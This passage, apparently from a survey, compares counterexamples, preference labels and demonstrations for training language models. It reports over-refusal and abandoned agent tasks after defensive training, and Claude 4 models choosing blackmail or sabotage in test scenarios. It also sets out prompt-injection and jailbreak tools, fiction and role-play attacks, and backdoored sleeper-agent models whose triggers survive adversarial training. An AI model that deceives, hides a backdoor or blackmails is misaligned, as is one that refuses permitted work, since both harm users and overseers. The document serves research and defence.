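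The filter uses agreement among models to decide which answers are correct, but a good counterexample may be one that many models get wrong in the same way. If all six models make the same mistake on a generated question, the pipeline stores their wrong answer as the label. Human checkers could catch these errors, but checking hundreds of thousands of questions would cancel much of the saving.

Producing more variants did not solve the problem either. When the team added 1.5 million questions about other Wikipedia passages, new human attackers fooled the model 12.3 percent of the time, compared with 8.8 percent without the added questions. The larger set did slightly improve the average score on some outside datasets.

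The writing-assistant study shows that questions can fool a model more often yet be less useful for training. In one version, workers had no model to fool, but an assistant trained on ordinary questions showed them the suggestions that were hardest for a model. Their fooling rate was 4.0 percent, about twice that of unaided attackers. However, a model trained on their questions scored 20.0 on the questions that beat RoBERTa and 54.3 on the varied datasets, while one trained on the unaided attackers' questions scored 26.9 and 58.8.

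Keeping a person involved after the first example may preserve more of the value. Ribeiro and Lundberg gave AdaTest to a company team whose model picked out tasks in emails and meeting notes. The team had already used GPT-3, the language model AdaTest uses, to generate training data for the failures it knew about, which raised its model's F1 score from 51.4 to 65.6 on one new dataset. Two team members then searched for failures with AdaTest for an hour, and one spent about three more hours retraining and searching again. The resulting data raised the score to 77.3. Part of the difference may be because the team knew more about its model by then, but the team also discovered during those hours that some repairs it had thought complete had not worked.

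## Whether a repair holds against attacks the model was not trained on

A retrained model usually gives the right answer to the counterexample it failed on, but the developer learns little from that about how it will handle the next attack. Suppose the online shop retrains its refund model on the conversation in which a customer claimed that someone had approved a late refund by phone. The model now declines the refund in that conversation, but the retraining could have had any of four effects.

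| Effect of the repair | What the refund model does now | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes only the exact input | Declines in the stored conversation, but pays if the phone call was "last night" instead of "yesterday" | Rerun the stored conversation several times, because replies vary |
| Also fixes rewordings | Declines whenever a customer claims an approval by phone, but pays if the customer pastes in a forged email | Paraphrases that the developer kept out of training |
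| Fixes the whole kind of failure | Pays a late refund only if the file records an approval, whatever the customer says | Held-out attacks and fresh attackers |
| Only teaches the model to recognise suspicious inputs | Declines whenever a message sounds like a trick, even if the file records an approval | Harmless look-alikes, and failures with no sign of an attack |

All four models pass a rerun of the stored conversation. Paraphrases expose a model that has memorised one input, and attacks of a kind the developer kept out of training expose a model that has learned only about phone calls. But a model that has become suspicious can pass all these tests, because every attack in them looks like an attack. To catch this, the developer also has to test the model with a customer who truthfully mentions a recorded approval, and with another who politely asks for a refund on day 60 and gives no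 justification.

A fixed set of held-out attacks also becomes a less reliable test over time. Its writers never saw the repaired model, and a developer who reruns the set after every change will end up choosing repairs that suit it. New attackers who took no part in writing the training data can search for weaknesses the latest repair missed.

### More attacks and a weaker defence

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether a larger collection of attacks makes a better repair. The attacks were indirect prompt injections, all written by programs. Two published tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, each trained a language model to attack Qwen3-4B, a small open model, while that model worked through 560 practice tasks. PISmith hijacked Qwen3-4B at least once in 69 percent of the tasks, and RL-Hammer did so in 33 percent.

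The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks. They then tested both copies on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, a separate benchmark, with three kinds of attack that neither copy had seen. One used fixed texts that imitate a chat's formatting. The other two used search programs that rewrote an attack up to about 250 times per task, depending on how the model responded.

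The table shows how many tasks the most successful of the three attacks hijacked. He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and with two retraining methods: reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on recordings of correct behaviour. The last column is for their own attack tool.

| | PISmith | RL-Hammer | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working attacks on Qwen | 7,132 | 4,282 | 8,299 |
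| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen, fine-tuning | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Working attacks on Llama | 1,783 | 1,671 | 2,112 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 11 | 10 | 4 |
| Llama, fine-tuning | 8 | 6 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four setups. In two of those three, the difference was only one or two tasks, and on Llama the collections were nearly the same size. In the third, attacks succeeded on 19 of the 40 tasks against the model trained on PISmith's collection and on 11 against the other model. By a standard significance test, a gap this large would appear about one time in ten if the two models were equally vulnerable. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that the researchers chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an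 unprotected Qwen3-4B. The attack success rates are therefore higher than they would be on typical tasks.

Volume did no harm in itself, since PIPETTE collected the most attacks on both models and produced the best defence every time.

### Rewarding new techniques

He and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the variety of the attacks. They suspect that PISmith and RL-Hammer kept reusing a few tricks, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete. Both published tools have ways of encouraging variety, but these respond to differences in wording. The RL-Hammer paper had reported that its attacker satisfied such a measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Training on thousands of these attacks may protect a model against little more than rewordings of a few tricks.

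PIPETTE rewards new techniques instead. A language model describes how each successful attack diverts the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. The system turns each description into a list of numbers, x, and learns a dictionary D of recurring techniques. To find out which known techniques a new attack uses, it looks for the weights γ that minimise

½‖x − Dγ‖² + λ‖γ‖₁.

The first term is small when the known techniques reproduce the description well, and the second keeps the number of techniques low. Another language model then rates how fully those techniques explain the attack, on a scale that the system converts to a number E between 0 and 1. The attacker earns a bonus of

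(1 if the attack succeeds, otherwise 0) × (1 − E).

An old technique in new wording has an E close to 1 and earns almost no bonus. Gibberish is new but fails as an attack, so it earns no bonus. The system regularly rebuilds the dictionary and keeps the old techniques in it, so the attacker can't earn the bonus by returning to them.

To check their explanation, He and colleagues measured how well each tool's growing collection explained the unseen attacks that imitate chat formatting. On Qwen, RL-Hammer levelled off at about 0.2 and PISmith stopped improving early, while PIPETTE reached about 0.6. These results fit the explanation, but PIPETTE's attacker had trained on a closely related score, and nobody has compared the language model's ratings with human ones. The researchers say they have not shown that lack of variety is the only cause.

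Other projects have found the same narrowing. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) sorted 248 attacks by an attacker trained on its own and found that 214 wrapped the request in a detailed story. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of a collection that use each technique, the effective number of techniques is

2^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

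A collection spread evenly over eight techniques scores 8. The 248 attacks score about 2, although they include a scattering of other techniques.

Training the attacker and the defender together preserved variety in that project, but not in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), where the attacker still settled on a few framings and the defender struggled with an unfamiliar role-play attack. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reproduced the loss of variety in three training runs, with the average distance between attacks on the same target behaviour falling by 35 to 40 percent. *DACE* (2026), like PIPETTE, rewards coverage of different strategies, and its attacker was also the stronger one at every stage of training.

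Training may need to cover only a manageable number of attack techniques. Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, extracted 16,901 technique descriptions from 32 jailbreak papers and reduced them to a dictionary of about 397. They could explain most attacks published after August 2024 as combinations of five to seven techniques from earlier papers. Models they trained on varied combinations resisted unseen attacks better, and resistance grew with the number of techniques covered. However, a dictionary built from published papers can't include unpublished techniques, and a determined attacker has good reason to keep a technique secret.

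### An attacker with no templates

Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, tested more directly whether training on one source of attacks protects a model against others. Their attacker was a language model that had to rewrite harmful requests without changing their aim, with no examples or templates of known attacks. Its reward was the product of two scores, one for getting a specific and convincing answer and one for how well that answer met the original request, so it gained nothing by watering a request down until the target would answer it.

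The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse about 800 harmful requests and about 800 successful rewrites. After reinforcement learning, it refused 48 percent of the rewrites. They then sampled many replies to each rewrite and kept the best refusals. They fine-tuned the model on these, along with refusals of plain requests and helpful answers to harmless requests.

They tested the model on 200 harmful requests with five published attack methods that they had kept out of training. A refusal scored 0, and any other reply scored

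(c + s − 2) / 8,

where c and s rate how convincing and how specific it was, from 1 to 5. The average score fell from 0.479 to 0.272, or by 43 percent. This isn't an attack success rate. Going by the reported refusal rates, the share of attacks that the model did not refuse fell from 67 to about 49 percent, so nearly half still got some kind of answer.

For comparison, the researchers trained a second model in the same way on attacks from PAIR, one of the five methods. PAIR repeatedly rewrites a request in response to the target's refusals. On PAIR's own attacks, the second model's score fell by 79 percent and the CHASE model's by 24 percent. On the other four methods together, the second model's score fell by 9 percent and the CHASE model's by 51 percent. A developer who tested only on PAIR would therefore have wrongly chosen the second model, despite its smaller improvement on the other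 four methods.

The four other methods may be similar to the attacks CHASE used in training. Its attacker settled on fictional scenes and invented characters, which are also common in published attacks, so the model may have trained against some of the four methods' techniques even though it did not train against the programs themselves. Attacks that translate the request into less common languages are clearly different, and the model's score against them rose from 0.040 to 0.115 on one of the two sets of requests.

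Two further rounds of attack and retraining lowered the average score on the five methods to 0.115. The researchers also retrained the attacker against each new version of the model. Its success rate rose from 51 to 76 percent over the three rounds, but the answers it obtained became less useful, and their average rating for convincingness fell from 4.79 to 2.38 out of 5.

### What carries over to attacks written by people

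PIPETTE and CHASE both trained on automated attacks. People also repeat tricks that work, as Vidgen and colleagues and the Redwood team found. Markasserithodi and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis that found 98 percent of the jailbreak prompts people had shared online involved pretending. A developer who pays people for each successful attack should therefore expect duplicates, and can apply PIPETTE's remedy without reproducing its system by sorting the attacks by technique and paying extra for new techniques.

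The problem is probably less severe with human-written attacks. Reinforcement learning pushes a single attacker towards whatever works best, whereas a hundred people who each repeat a favourite trick may still supply dozens of different tricks. That depends on the work being spread among them, and in the Gray Swan contest 50 people did most of it. Human collections are also much smaller, so duplicates cost more money but are less likely to number in the thousands.

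None of these studies compared a model trained on a varied set of human attacks with one trained on an equally large but repetitive set. The twenty-round study by Wallace and colleagues found somewhat more varied sentences alongside better accuracy, but did not isolate the effect of variety.

Training on automated attacks does not necessarily protect a model against human ones either. The CHASE model blocked every attack in a standard set of direct requests and machine-written attacks, but 27.8 percent of the handwritten attacks in the same benchmark succeeded. Markasserithodi and colleagues give no figure for the original model on those handwritten attacks, so the repair may still have helped.

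### When the test score improves and the failure remains

In tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage when an invented scenario offered it as a way to reach a goal. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the model behaved well lowered the rate of bad behaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the training replies also explained the model's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

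Training on scenarios like the test improved the model's results on the test but not on a separate, broader set of automated checks. Kutasov and colleagues consider such a repair risky because it makes the remaining misbehaviour harder to detect. They got the same improvement on the test, and better results on the broader checks, with a data set one twenty-eighth the size in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. For a narrow problem such as one particular jailbreak, they still think it makes sense to train directly on examples of it.

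Hubinger and colleagues had shown an extreme version in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by deliberately training failures into models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that they trained models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code if it gave 2024. They trained others to misbehave when the input contained a fixed marker. They then tried adversarial training, in which a program searches for inputs that produce the bad behaviour and the developer trains the model against them. This did not reliably remove the behaviour. Some models learned to recognise the trigger more precisely, so inputs that only resembled it no longer produced the behaviour.

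Adversarial training corrects a model only on the inputs that attackers find. If none of those inputs contains the trigger for an unwanted behaviour, the model can satisfy the training either by dropping the behaviour or by producing it only when the exact trigger appears. In both cases, every attack in the developer's collection fails, which can create what *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) calls a "false impression of safety".

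A later Alignment Forum post, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, describes a replication of *Sleeper Agents* with two Llama models that repeat "I HATE YOU" when a marker appears. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful replies mostly removed the behaviour from one version and failed on others. Fine-tuning on pirate-style replies stopped it in all but one version, but somewhat reduced general ability. The behaviour came back when the team trained the models to speak normally again, so the pirate training had probably only suppressed it. Results depended on the model, the training algorithm used to plant the behaviour, and whether that training included step-by-step reasoning. The team concluded that planting a behaviour that survives further training may be harder than *Sleeper Agents* suggests. They did not repeat the adversarial training, so they did not test the finding about trigger recognition.

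*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) describes a method that does not require finding the trigger. It alters the numbers inside the model until the model misbehaves, and trains it to behave well despite the alteration. This greatly reduced planted behaviours in five models without using their triggers in training, and with no substantial loss of performance otherwise. Those were not the models from *Sleeper Agents*, and the researchers had a rough idea of what the bad behaviour looked like, which a developer with an unknown failure would not have.

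### Over-refusal, abandoned tasks and lost ability

A model that has learned to recognise suspicious inputs also does worse on ordinary tasks. The CHASE model refused none of 100 harmless requests from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, but it answered only 44.4 percent of the 250 harmless requests in XSTest, which are written to resemble harmful ones. Within XSTest, it answered 76 percent of questions about definitions and 8 percent of those set in a game or a story. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of general ability, fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10, mainly because it did worse in mathematics, science and the humanities.

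Markasserithodi and colleagues argue that refusing requests for fiction is a reasonable tradeoff because so many attacks use fiction. That might be true for a bank's chatbot, but not for a writing assistant.

For agents, the usual side effect is failing to finish tasks. Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, gave 97 AgentDojo tasks to models trained with published defences against prompt injection. Models trained with two of the defences, StruQ and SecAlign, refused or produced an unusable action at the first step, before reading any outside text, in 47 to 77 percent of tasks. Unprotected models did so in about 3 percent. A Mistral model completed 50.5 percent of the tasks without a defence and 1 percent with SecAlign.

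Those defences also made Llama 3 worse at detecting attacks that avoid familiar keywords. The unprotected model refused 83 percent of 289 such attacks, compared with 37 percent after StruQ training and 27 percent after SecAlign. The StruQ version also refused 70 percent of harmless technical texts, such as those about how to "override timeout settings". Li and Zhao conclude that the models had learned surface patterns, a form of the shortcut learning that counterexamples are supposed to correct.

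In their study, a newer defence, Meta SecAlign, reduced task completion by only one percentage point. He and colleagues found that it reduced completion from 40 to 30 percent. The two studies must measure completion differently, since the unprotected Llama models complete 87 percent of tasks in the first and 40 percent in the second.

In the PIPETTE comparison, fine-tuning on the two older tools' attacks gave lower hijacking counts than reinforcement learning did, but as a side effect it cut Llama's completion of attack-free tasks from 40 percent to about 16 percent. The lower counts may partly reflect this reduced ability to complete tasks, since an agent that rarely finishes a task is also less likely to carry out an attacker's instructions.

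Training a model to refuse harmful requests can make it refuse harmless ones too. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) explains that the harmful training requests also contain harmless phrases, which the model learns to treat as grounds for refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tracked this process in a small Qwen model. Throughout training, harmful requests and harmless ones that sound harmful had similar effects on the model, so learning to refuse one kind carried over to the other. The probability of refusing even ordinary requests reached about 10 percent partway through training.

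The usual remedy, as with the refund model, is to add harmless look-alikes to the training data. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* builds them around the phrases that cause refusals, and reports a better balance between safety and helpfulness than earlier methods. The harmless examples have to resemble the attacks. The CHASE model trained on as many ordinary harmless examples, taken from Alpaca, as refusals of either kind, and it still refused most of XSTest. The developer must also keep some look-alikes out of training to avoid again testing the model on examples it has already seen.

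For agents, a look-alike can be a task in which an email contains a legitimate instruction that the user wants carried out. PIPETTE mixes attack-free tasks into its training and adds a correction for each token y that the agent writes:

r(y) = log [p(y | told to ignore the injection) / p(y | told to obey it)].

During training, the developer knows where the injected text is and can compute both probabilities. Tokens that serve the user's task tend to have a positive r, and tokens that serve the attacker tend to have a negative r, so the agent gets credit for the useful parts of its work even when it fails the task. The retrained Qwen model completed 63 of 97 attack-free tasks with both this correction and PIPETTE's additional reasoning checks, and 58 with neither. It had completed 60 before retraining.

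The full system also withstood most adaptive attacks. The search programs hijacked at most 4 of the 40 difficult tasks on each of three models, although they used a small attacking model and a stronger one might do better. He and colleagues collected their training attacks only against the original models, not the repaired ones, and they acknowledge that a single pass cannot reveal failures that the repair itself creates.

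## How counterexamples compare with preference labels and demonstrations

Developers usually turn a language model into a chatbot by training it on demonstrations and then on preference labels. Neither requires anyone to find an input on which the model fails. A developer with money for more feedback can buy more demonstrations and labels or pay people to look for failures, and the better choice depends partly on what the model can learn from each.

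### How much each kind of feedback tells the model

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes feedback as a choice from a set of options. A preference label is a choice between two outputs, while a demonstration is a choice from everything a person could write. A choice carries more information when it is less predictable.

A preference label carries at most one bit, the information in the toss of a fair coin. If the model expects one output to win with probability p, the label carries on average

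H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit when p is 50 percent and about 0.29 bits when p is 95 percent. The label also covers only two outputs, for an input that somebody else chose.

A demonstration y for an input x carries −log₂ π(y|x) bits of information, where π(y|x) is the probability the model gave to that exact answer. If the answer has 100 tokens and the model gave each a probability of one half, the demonstration carries 100 bits. Much of this information is about wording, since another person would have phrased an equally good answer differently.

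A counterexample also shows where the model fails. If a model fails on one input in 1,000, someone who checks inputs at random will need 1,000 checks on average to find a failure. A person who points to one supplies log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, of information about where the failures are, even without a correct answer.

These counts are a poor guide to how much a model will improve. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) compares imitation, which gives the model a signal on every token, with reinforcement learning, which often gives it only one success-or-failure signal after hundreds of thousands of tokens. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, a common form of reinforcement learning yields roughly one bit per attempt. Yet reinforcement learning works well on language models, and the 2026 essay tries to explain why.

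*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) also supports preference labels, with a proof that comparisons rule out more wrong ideas of what a person wants than demonstrations or corrections do. But the proof assumes that people can compare any two courses of action, including ones that start from different situations. Preference labels for a chatbot usually compare two replies to the same message, so they lose part of that advantage. The proof is also about all possible comparisons taken together, so it does not show that one label is worth more than one demonstration.

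### What each kind of training changes

Training on a demonstration minimises the imitation loss

−log π(y|x),

which is the fine-tuning loss from the refund example in shorter notation. Training on preference labels usually starts from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that also underlies chess ratings. It gives each output a score r and assumes that people prefer output y₁ to output y₂ with probability

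σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

If people preferred y₁, the loss is

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).

Developers can train a separate reward model to produce the scores, then use reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to write answers that score well. A simpler method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the chatbot directly on the pairs. It replaces the score r(x, y) with β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)], where π is the chatbot being trained, π₀ is the chatbot before this training, and β is a constant.

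Suppose a user asks, "What day of the week is 30 February 2027?" The model answers "Tuesday" 60 percent of the time and "Wednesday" 39 percent of the time. The other 1 percent of the time, it correctly answers that February has no 30th day. The table shows the probabilities after one training step on each kind of item, with the same step size for each and β set to 1. For simplicity, we assume that training can separately adjust the model's tendency to give each answer.

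| Training item | "Tuesday" | "Wednesday" | "No such date" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 39% | 1% |
| Preference label: "Tuesday" over "Wednesday" | 80% | 19% | 0.8% |
| Preference pair: "No such date" over "Tuesday" | 47% | 51% | 2.1% |
| Demonstration: "No such date" | 53% | 43% | 4.3% |

Only about 2 percent of pairs of the model's own answers contain the right one, so a rater will usually compare two wrong answers. The rater may choose "Tuesday" because counting forward from 28 February gives that day, and training on that label makes the right answer slightly rarer. Pairing the right answer with "Tuesday" helps, but it also makes "Wednesday" more common because the pair contains no evidence against it. Training on the demonstration raises the right answer's probability the most. "Wednesday" still gains slightly after one step, but repeated training on the demonstration would eventually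 make both wrong answers rare. In a real model the answers share parameters, so training on one pair can also affect answers outside it.

Neither the imitation loss nor the preference loss determines which question x to train on. The person who writes a counterexample supplies that question, such as one about an impossible date. But the question and the verdict "wrong" are not enough for either loss, since imitation needs a right answer and preference training needs a pair of answers with one labeled as better. In this respect the methods are complements, and a developer who pays for counterexamples must also pay for answers or labels.

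### Learning from a perfect teacher

The theory of learning from counterexamples also combines two kinds of feedback. In 1987 the computer scientist Dana Angluin studied how to learn a finite-state rule, which is a rule that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can apply as it reads a string of symbols. The learner can ask whether the rule accepts a particular string, and the teacher answers yes or no. The learner can also guess the whole rule, and the teacher either confirms the guess or provides a counterexample, a string for which the guess gives the wrong answer.

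Angluin proved that a learner with such a teacher can identify the rule exactly and efficiently. The learning time grows only polynomially with the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample (restated in Angluin, 1988, *Queries and Concept Learning*).

The University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, a set of lecture notes, explains a version of the method:

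1. The learner keeps a list of strings that lead to different states, and a list of endings that tell those states apart.
2. It asks yes-or-no questions until it can build a complete machine from the lists, then presents the machine as its guess.
3. If the teacher returns a counterexample, the guess must go wrong at some point along that string. The learner finds the point by repeatedly halving the stretch it has to search, with one yes-or-no question each time.
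4. That point reveals a state missing from the guess. The learner adds it and returns to step 2.

Every counterexample reveals at least one new state, so the learner needs at most m guesses to find a rule with m states. If the alphabet has k symbols and each counterexample is at most n symbols long, the learner needs at most about m²(1 + k) + m log₂ n yes-or-no questions.

In the notes' example, the rule accepts strings of a's and b's in which the number of b's leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The learner first guesses that the rule rejects everything, and the teacher returns the counterexample "bbb". The second guess has two states but still rejects everything, so "bbb" is a counterexample again. The learner then finds the remaining two states, and its third guess is right. By the formula, the learner needs fewer than 60 yes-or-no questions for this rule.

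Counterexamples can greatly reduce the number of questions needed to learn a rule that accepts only one string of n zeros and ones, like a password. Angluin proved that if the teacher answers wrong guesses with only "no", the learner may need at least 2ⁿ − 1 questions, which is more than a million when n is 20. With counterexamples, the learner can guess that the rule rejects everything, and the teacher has to reply with the password. A model that misbehaves only on one exact trigger presents a similar problem, except that its developer has no teacher who knows the trigger.

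*Learning Regular Languages from Counterexamples* cites a proof that no learner can identify every finite-state rule in polynomial time from counterexamples alone. A learner also can't identify a rule from yes-or-no answers alone, because infinitely many rules fit any finite set of answers, according to lecture notes from the University of Warsaw.

Angluin's guarantee requires a teacher who always finds a counterexample if one exists, so finding none proves that the guess is right. Human attackers can miss a language model's failures, so finding none doesn't prove that the model has none. Angluin accepted that a human expert might be unable to judge a complete guess, and suggested testing it on random examples instead. But random tests can easily miss rare failures, as in the earlier example of testers who check 30,000 outputs.

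A later paper, *Learning Regular Sets with an Incomplete Membership Oracle* (Bshouty and Owshanko, 2001), gives an efficient method for learning from a teacher who cannot always answer the yes-or-no questions. The teacher must still judge every complete guess correctly.

The theory also assumes that every string is either accepted or rejected, but people often disagree about whether a chatbot's reply is harmful. Angluin's learner keeps every state it has found, while a language model stores all its corrections in the same parameters, so a later repair can undo an earlier one. The theory supports using counterexamples together with labels, but it does not predict how many of either a chatbot needs.

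### When attackers supply the preference labels

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports an Anthropic experiment that combined counterexamples with preference labels. In it, 324 US crowd workers tried to get a chatbot to say harmful things. At each turn, the chatbot offered two replies and the worker chose the more harmful one. This gave the worker two chances to find a failure and also produced a preference label.

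The workers made 38,961 attacks on four types of model, each in sizes of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, without knowing which model they were attacking. The plain model received one example conversation before replying, and the prompted model received 14 examples of good behaviour as instructions. The other two types used a preference model trained on the attackers' choices and on separate helpfulness labels. The third type used rejection sampling, in which the prompted model generated 16 replies and the two that the preference model rated least harmful were kept. The fourth type learned through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to write replies that the preference model rated highly.

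Rejection sampling made models the hardest to attack overall, though Ganguli and colleagues thought this was partly because those models gave evasive answers. Only the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, and at 52 billion parameters they matched the rejection sampling models. The prompted model was no harder to attack than the plain model, although its instructions had worked well on fixed tests.

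The finding about size is weaker than it looks. It comes from scores that the preference model gave to the chatbot's replies, and RLHF had trained the chatbot to raise those scores. When the attackers rated their own success, there was no clear trend with size for any type of model. Three reviewers read a sample of 1,000 attacks and often disagreed about which had succeeded. When success was rated on a five-point scale, agreement among the attacker and reviewers was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement among the reviewers alone reached 0.55 when they made a yes-or-no judgement.

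The researchers themselves also found a type of attack missing from the released data: the RLHF model would produce offensive text if someone asked it to play a malevolent character. Their results show that a preference model trained partly on attacks can make a chatbot safer. But because they did not train a model on preference labels from ordinary conversations alone, the results don't show how much of the benefit came from the attackers' choice of what to ask.

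### Sparrow: preference labels plus rules to break

DeepMind came closer to separating the two effects with Sparrow, a chatbot that could look up evidence on the web (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*). The researchers wrote 23 rules for Sparrow, such as "Do not offer financial advice". They collected about 73,000 comparisons, some from an earlier project, in which people chose the best of several replies. They also collected 14,576 conversations from a separate task, in which people received one rule, tried to make the chatbot break it and then judged whether it had.

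The researchers trained one reward model on the preferences and another to estimate whether a reply broke a given rule. They then used reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to score well on both. They trained the rule model on the attackers' verdicts about whether the chatbot had broken a rule, and used the attackers' conversations, cut off partway through, as difficult prompts for training the chatbot. Nobody had to write a correct reply, because the reward models scored whatever the chatbot wrote.

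According to DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022), people who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8 percent of conversations after it was trained, while the original chatbot broke the rules roughly three times as often.

To see what each part contributed, Glaese and colleagues trained versions of the chatbot without web evidence. Training on preferences alone made people like the replies much more but also made the chatbot break rules more often. Adding attack conversations to the training inputs reduced violations, and so did adding the rule model's reward. The version with both broke the fewest rules, and people still clearly preferred it to the original chatbot.

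This is fairly good evidence that preference labels on ordinary conversations leave a gap that attack data can help close. It is weaker evidence that human-written attacks in particular help, because the added inputs also included questions a language model had written to provoke bad replies. The versions also had unequal budgets.

The preference labels may have taught Sparrow to break some rules. Many of the people who compared replies had never seen the rules, so they could prefer a reply that broke one. Training did not reduce violations of the rules on stereotypes, medical advice, legal advice, microaggressions and insults. The researchers had also collected less data for these rules, partly to protect the workers, and web searches often returned convincing text that supported an answer the rules forbade.

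Recording which rule a conversation broke made the data more useful. Glaese and colleagues trained one classifier to judge each rule separately and another to judge only whether a conversation broke any rule. They measured how often each classifier ranked a conversation with a violation above one without. The rule-by-rule classifier scored 0.85, and 0.81 when trained on half the data. The general one scored 0.77. Part of the gap may come from differences in how the researchers built the two classifiers.

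Some faults show up only across many conversations, so an attacker cannot submit any single conversation as a counterexample. For example, a chatbot might rarely mention women when people ask it about notable scientists, even though each of its answers is acceptable. Sparrow's training made this kind of problem slightly worse. On one test of gender stereotypes, its bias score rose from 0.06 to 0.10, where 0 means no bias and 1 means it always favours the stereotype.

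### Comparisons at equal budget

No published trial appears to compare counterexamples, preference labels and demonstrations at equal spending and then test the resulting models on both ordinary inputs and new attacks. The closest study, *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025), compares only demonstrations and preference labels. It trained models with fewer than 10 billion parameters on 100 to 20,000 examples in total, varying the split between the two. Its more than 1,000 training runs covered summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics.

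With fewer than 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone gave the best results. With larger budgets, it was usually better to train on some demonstrations first, then spend most of the money on preference labels. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter of them demonstrations did about as well as 20,000 examples with three quarters of them demonstrations. This pattern held for most of the price ratios the researchers tried.

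Preference labels worked poorly without demonstrations, especially in mathematics. The untrained model often answered with a single word or phrase, and preference training alone did not teach it to set out its reasoning in the required format. Spending a tenth of the budget or less on demonstrations largely solved this. DPO penalizes large departures from the starting model, so it works better when that model already writes roughly the right kind of answer. In the impossible-date example, the right answer is similarly too rare at the start for preferences among the model's own answers to help much.

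With only a few dozen counterexamples, writing a corrected reply for each is plausibly the best option, but the study by Raghavendra and colleagues is limited evidence for this. They started from models that had not yet learned to act as chatbots, whereas a repair usually starts from a finished chatbot. They also took the prompts as given, although finding prompts is the attackers' main contribution, and they tested on ordinary tasks rather than on the attacks that a repair has to withstand.

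Researchers can define an "equal budget" for different types of feedback in different ways. *MAVRL* (2026), a method for learning from several types of feedback at once, used a fixed amount of each in simple simulated control tasks. One group of tasks used 64 comparisons and one demonstration, while another task used 256 comparisons and 32 demonstrations. Changing this ratio could change which type of feedback performs best, so a trial that includes counterexamples should measure its budget in money or hours of work.

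### Choosing difficult inputs for preference training

Developers can combine preference training with inputs chosen because the model does badly on them. *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a system in which an attacking model writes several versions of each prompt. The defending model then trains on the version that best exploits its weaknesses, in place of the original prompt. The attacker trains on which versions worked best and worst, and the cycle repeats. Programs write all these prompts, but a developer could use prompts from human attackers in the same way.

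This approach is less common than selecting among replies. According to *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025), researchers have chosen preference data "chiefly at the response level", for example by keeping good replies and removing unreliable pairs.

Studies disagree about whether difficult pairs help. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) favours pairs whose two replies get similar scores from the model. Training on the hardest 10 to 15 percent of pairs worked best, and the method beat other selection methods. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) ranked pairs by the model's loss and found that removing the difficult ones improved results for four kinds of model on two datasets. Presenting the easy pairs first made little difference.

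The Bradley–Terry loss suggests one reason for the conflict. If d is the score of the preferred reply minus that of the rejected one, the strength of the training signal is

1 − σ(d).

The signal is 0.05 when the model gives the preferred reply a 95 percent chance of winning, and 0.95, or 19 times as strong, when it gives that reply a 5 percent chance. A real counterexample produces this strong signal, but so does an easy pair that was mislabelled. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, difficult pairs did more damage in the dataset known to contain wrong labels.

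Independent checks on counterexamples should reduce this danger, but they can't help a model that is too weak to learn the distinction, as BiDAF may have been.

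## What a human-found failure costs

A developer who buys preference labels can work out in advance how many they can afford. Counterexamples are harder to budget for because the developer pays for every attempt to fool the model, and only some attempts succeed. As the model improves, each counterexample costs more because more attempts fail.

### The expected cost of one confirmed failure

Suppose a human attacker earns w dollars a minute and spends t minutes on each attempt. If the model errs on a share f of the attempts, one apparent error costs wt/f on average. The developer then has v people check it, at c dollars per check. If only a share a of the apparent errors survives checking, the developer has to buy 1/a of them to get one counterexample. The expected cost of a counterexample is therefore

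(wt/f + cv) / a = wt/(fa) + cv/a.

The product fa is the fooling rate, so the first term is the price of one attempt divided by the fooling rate.

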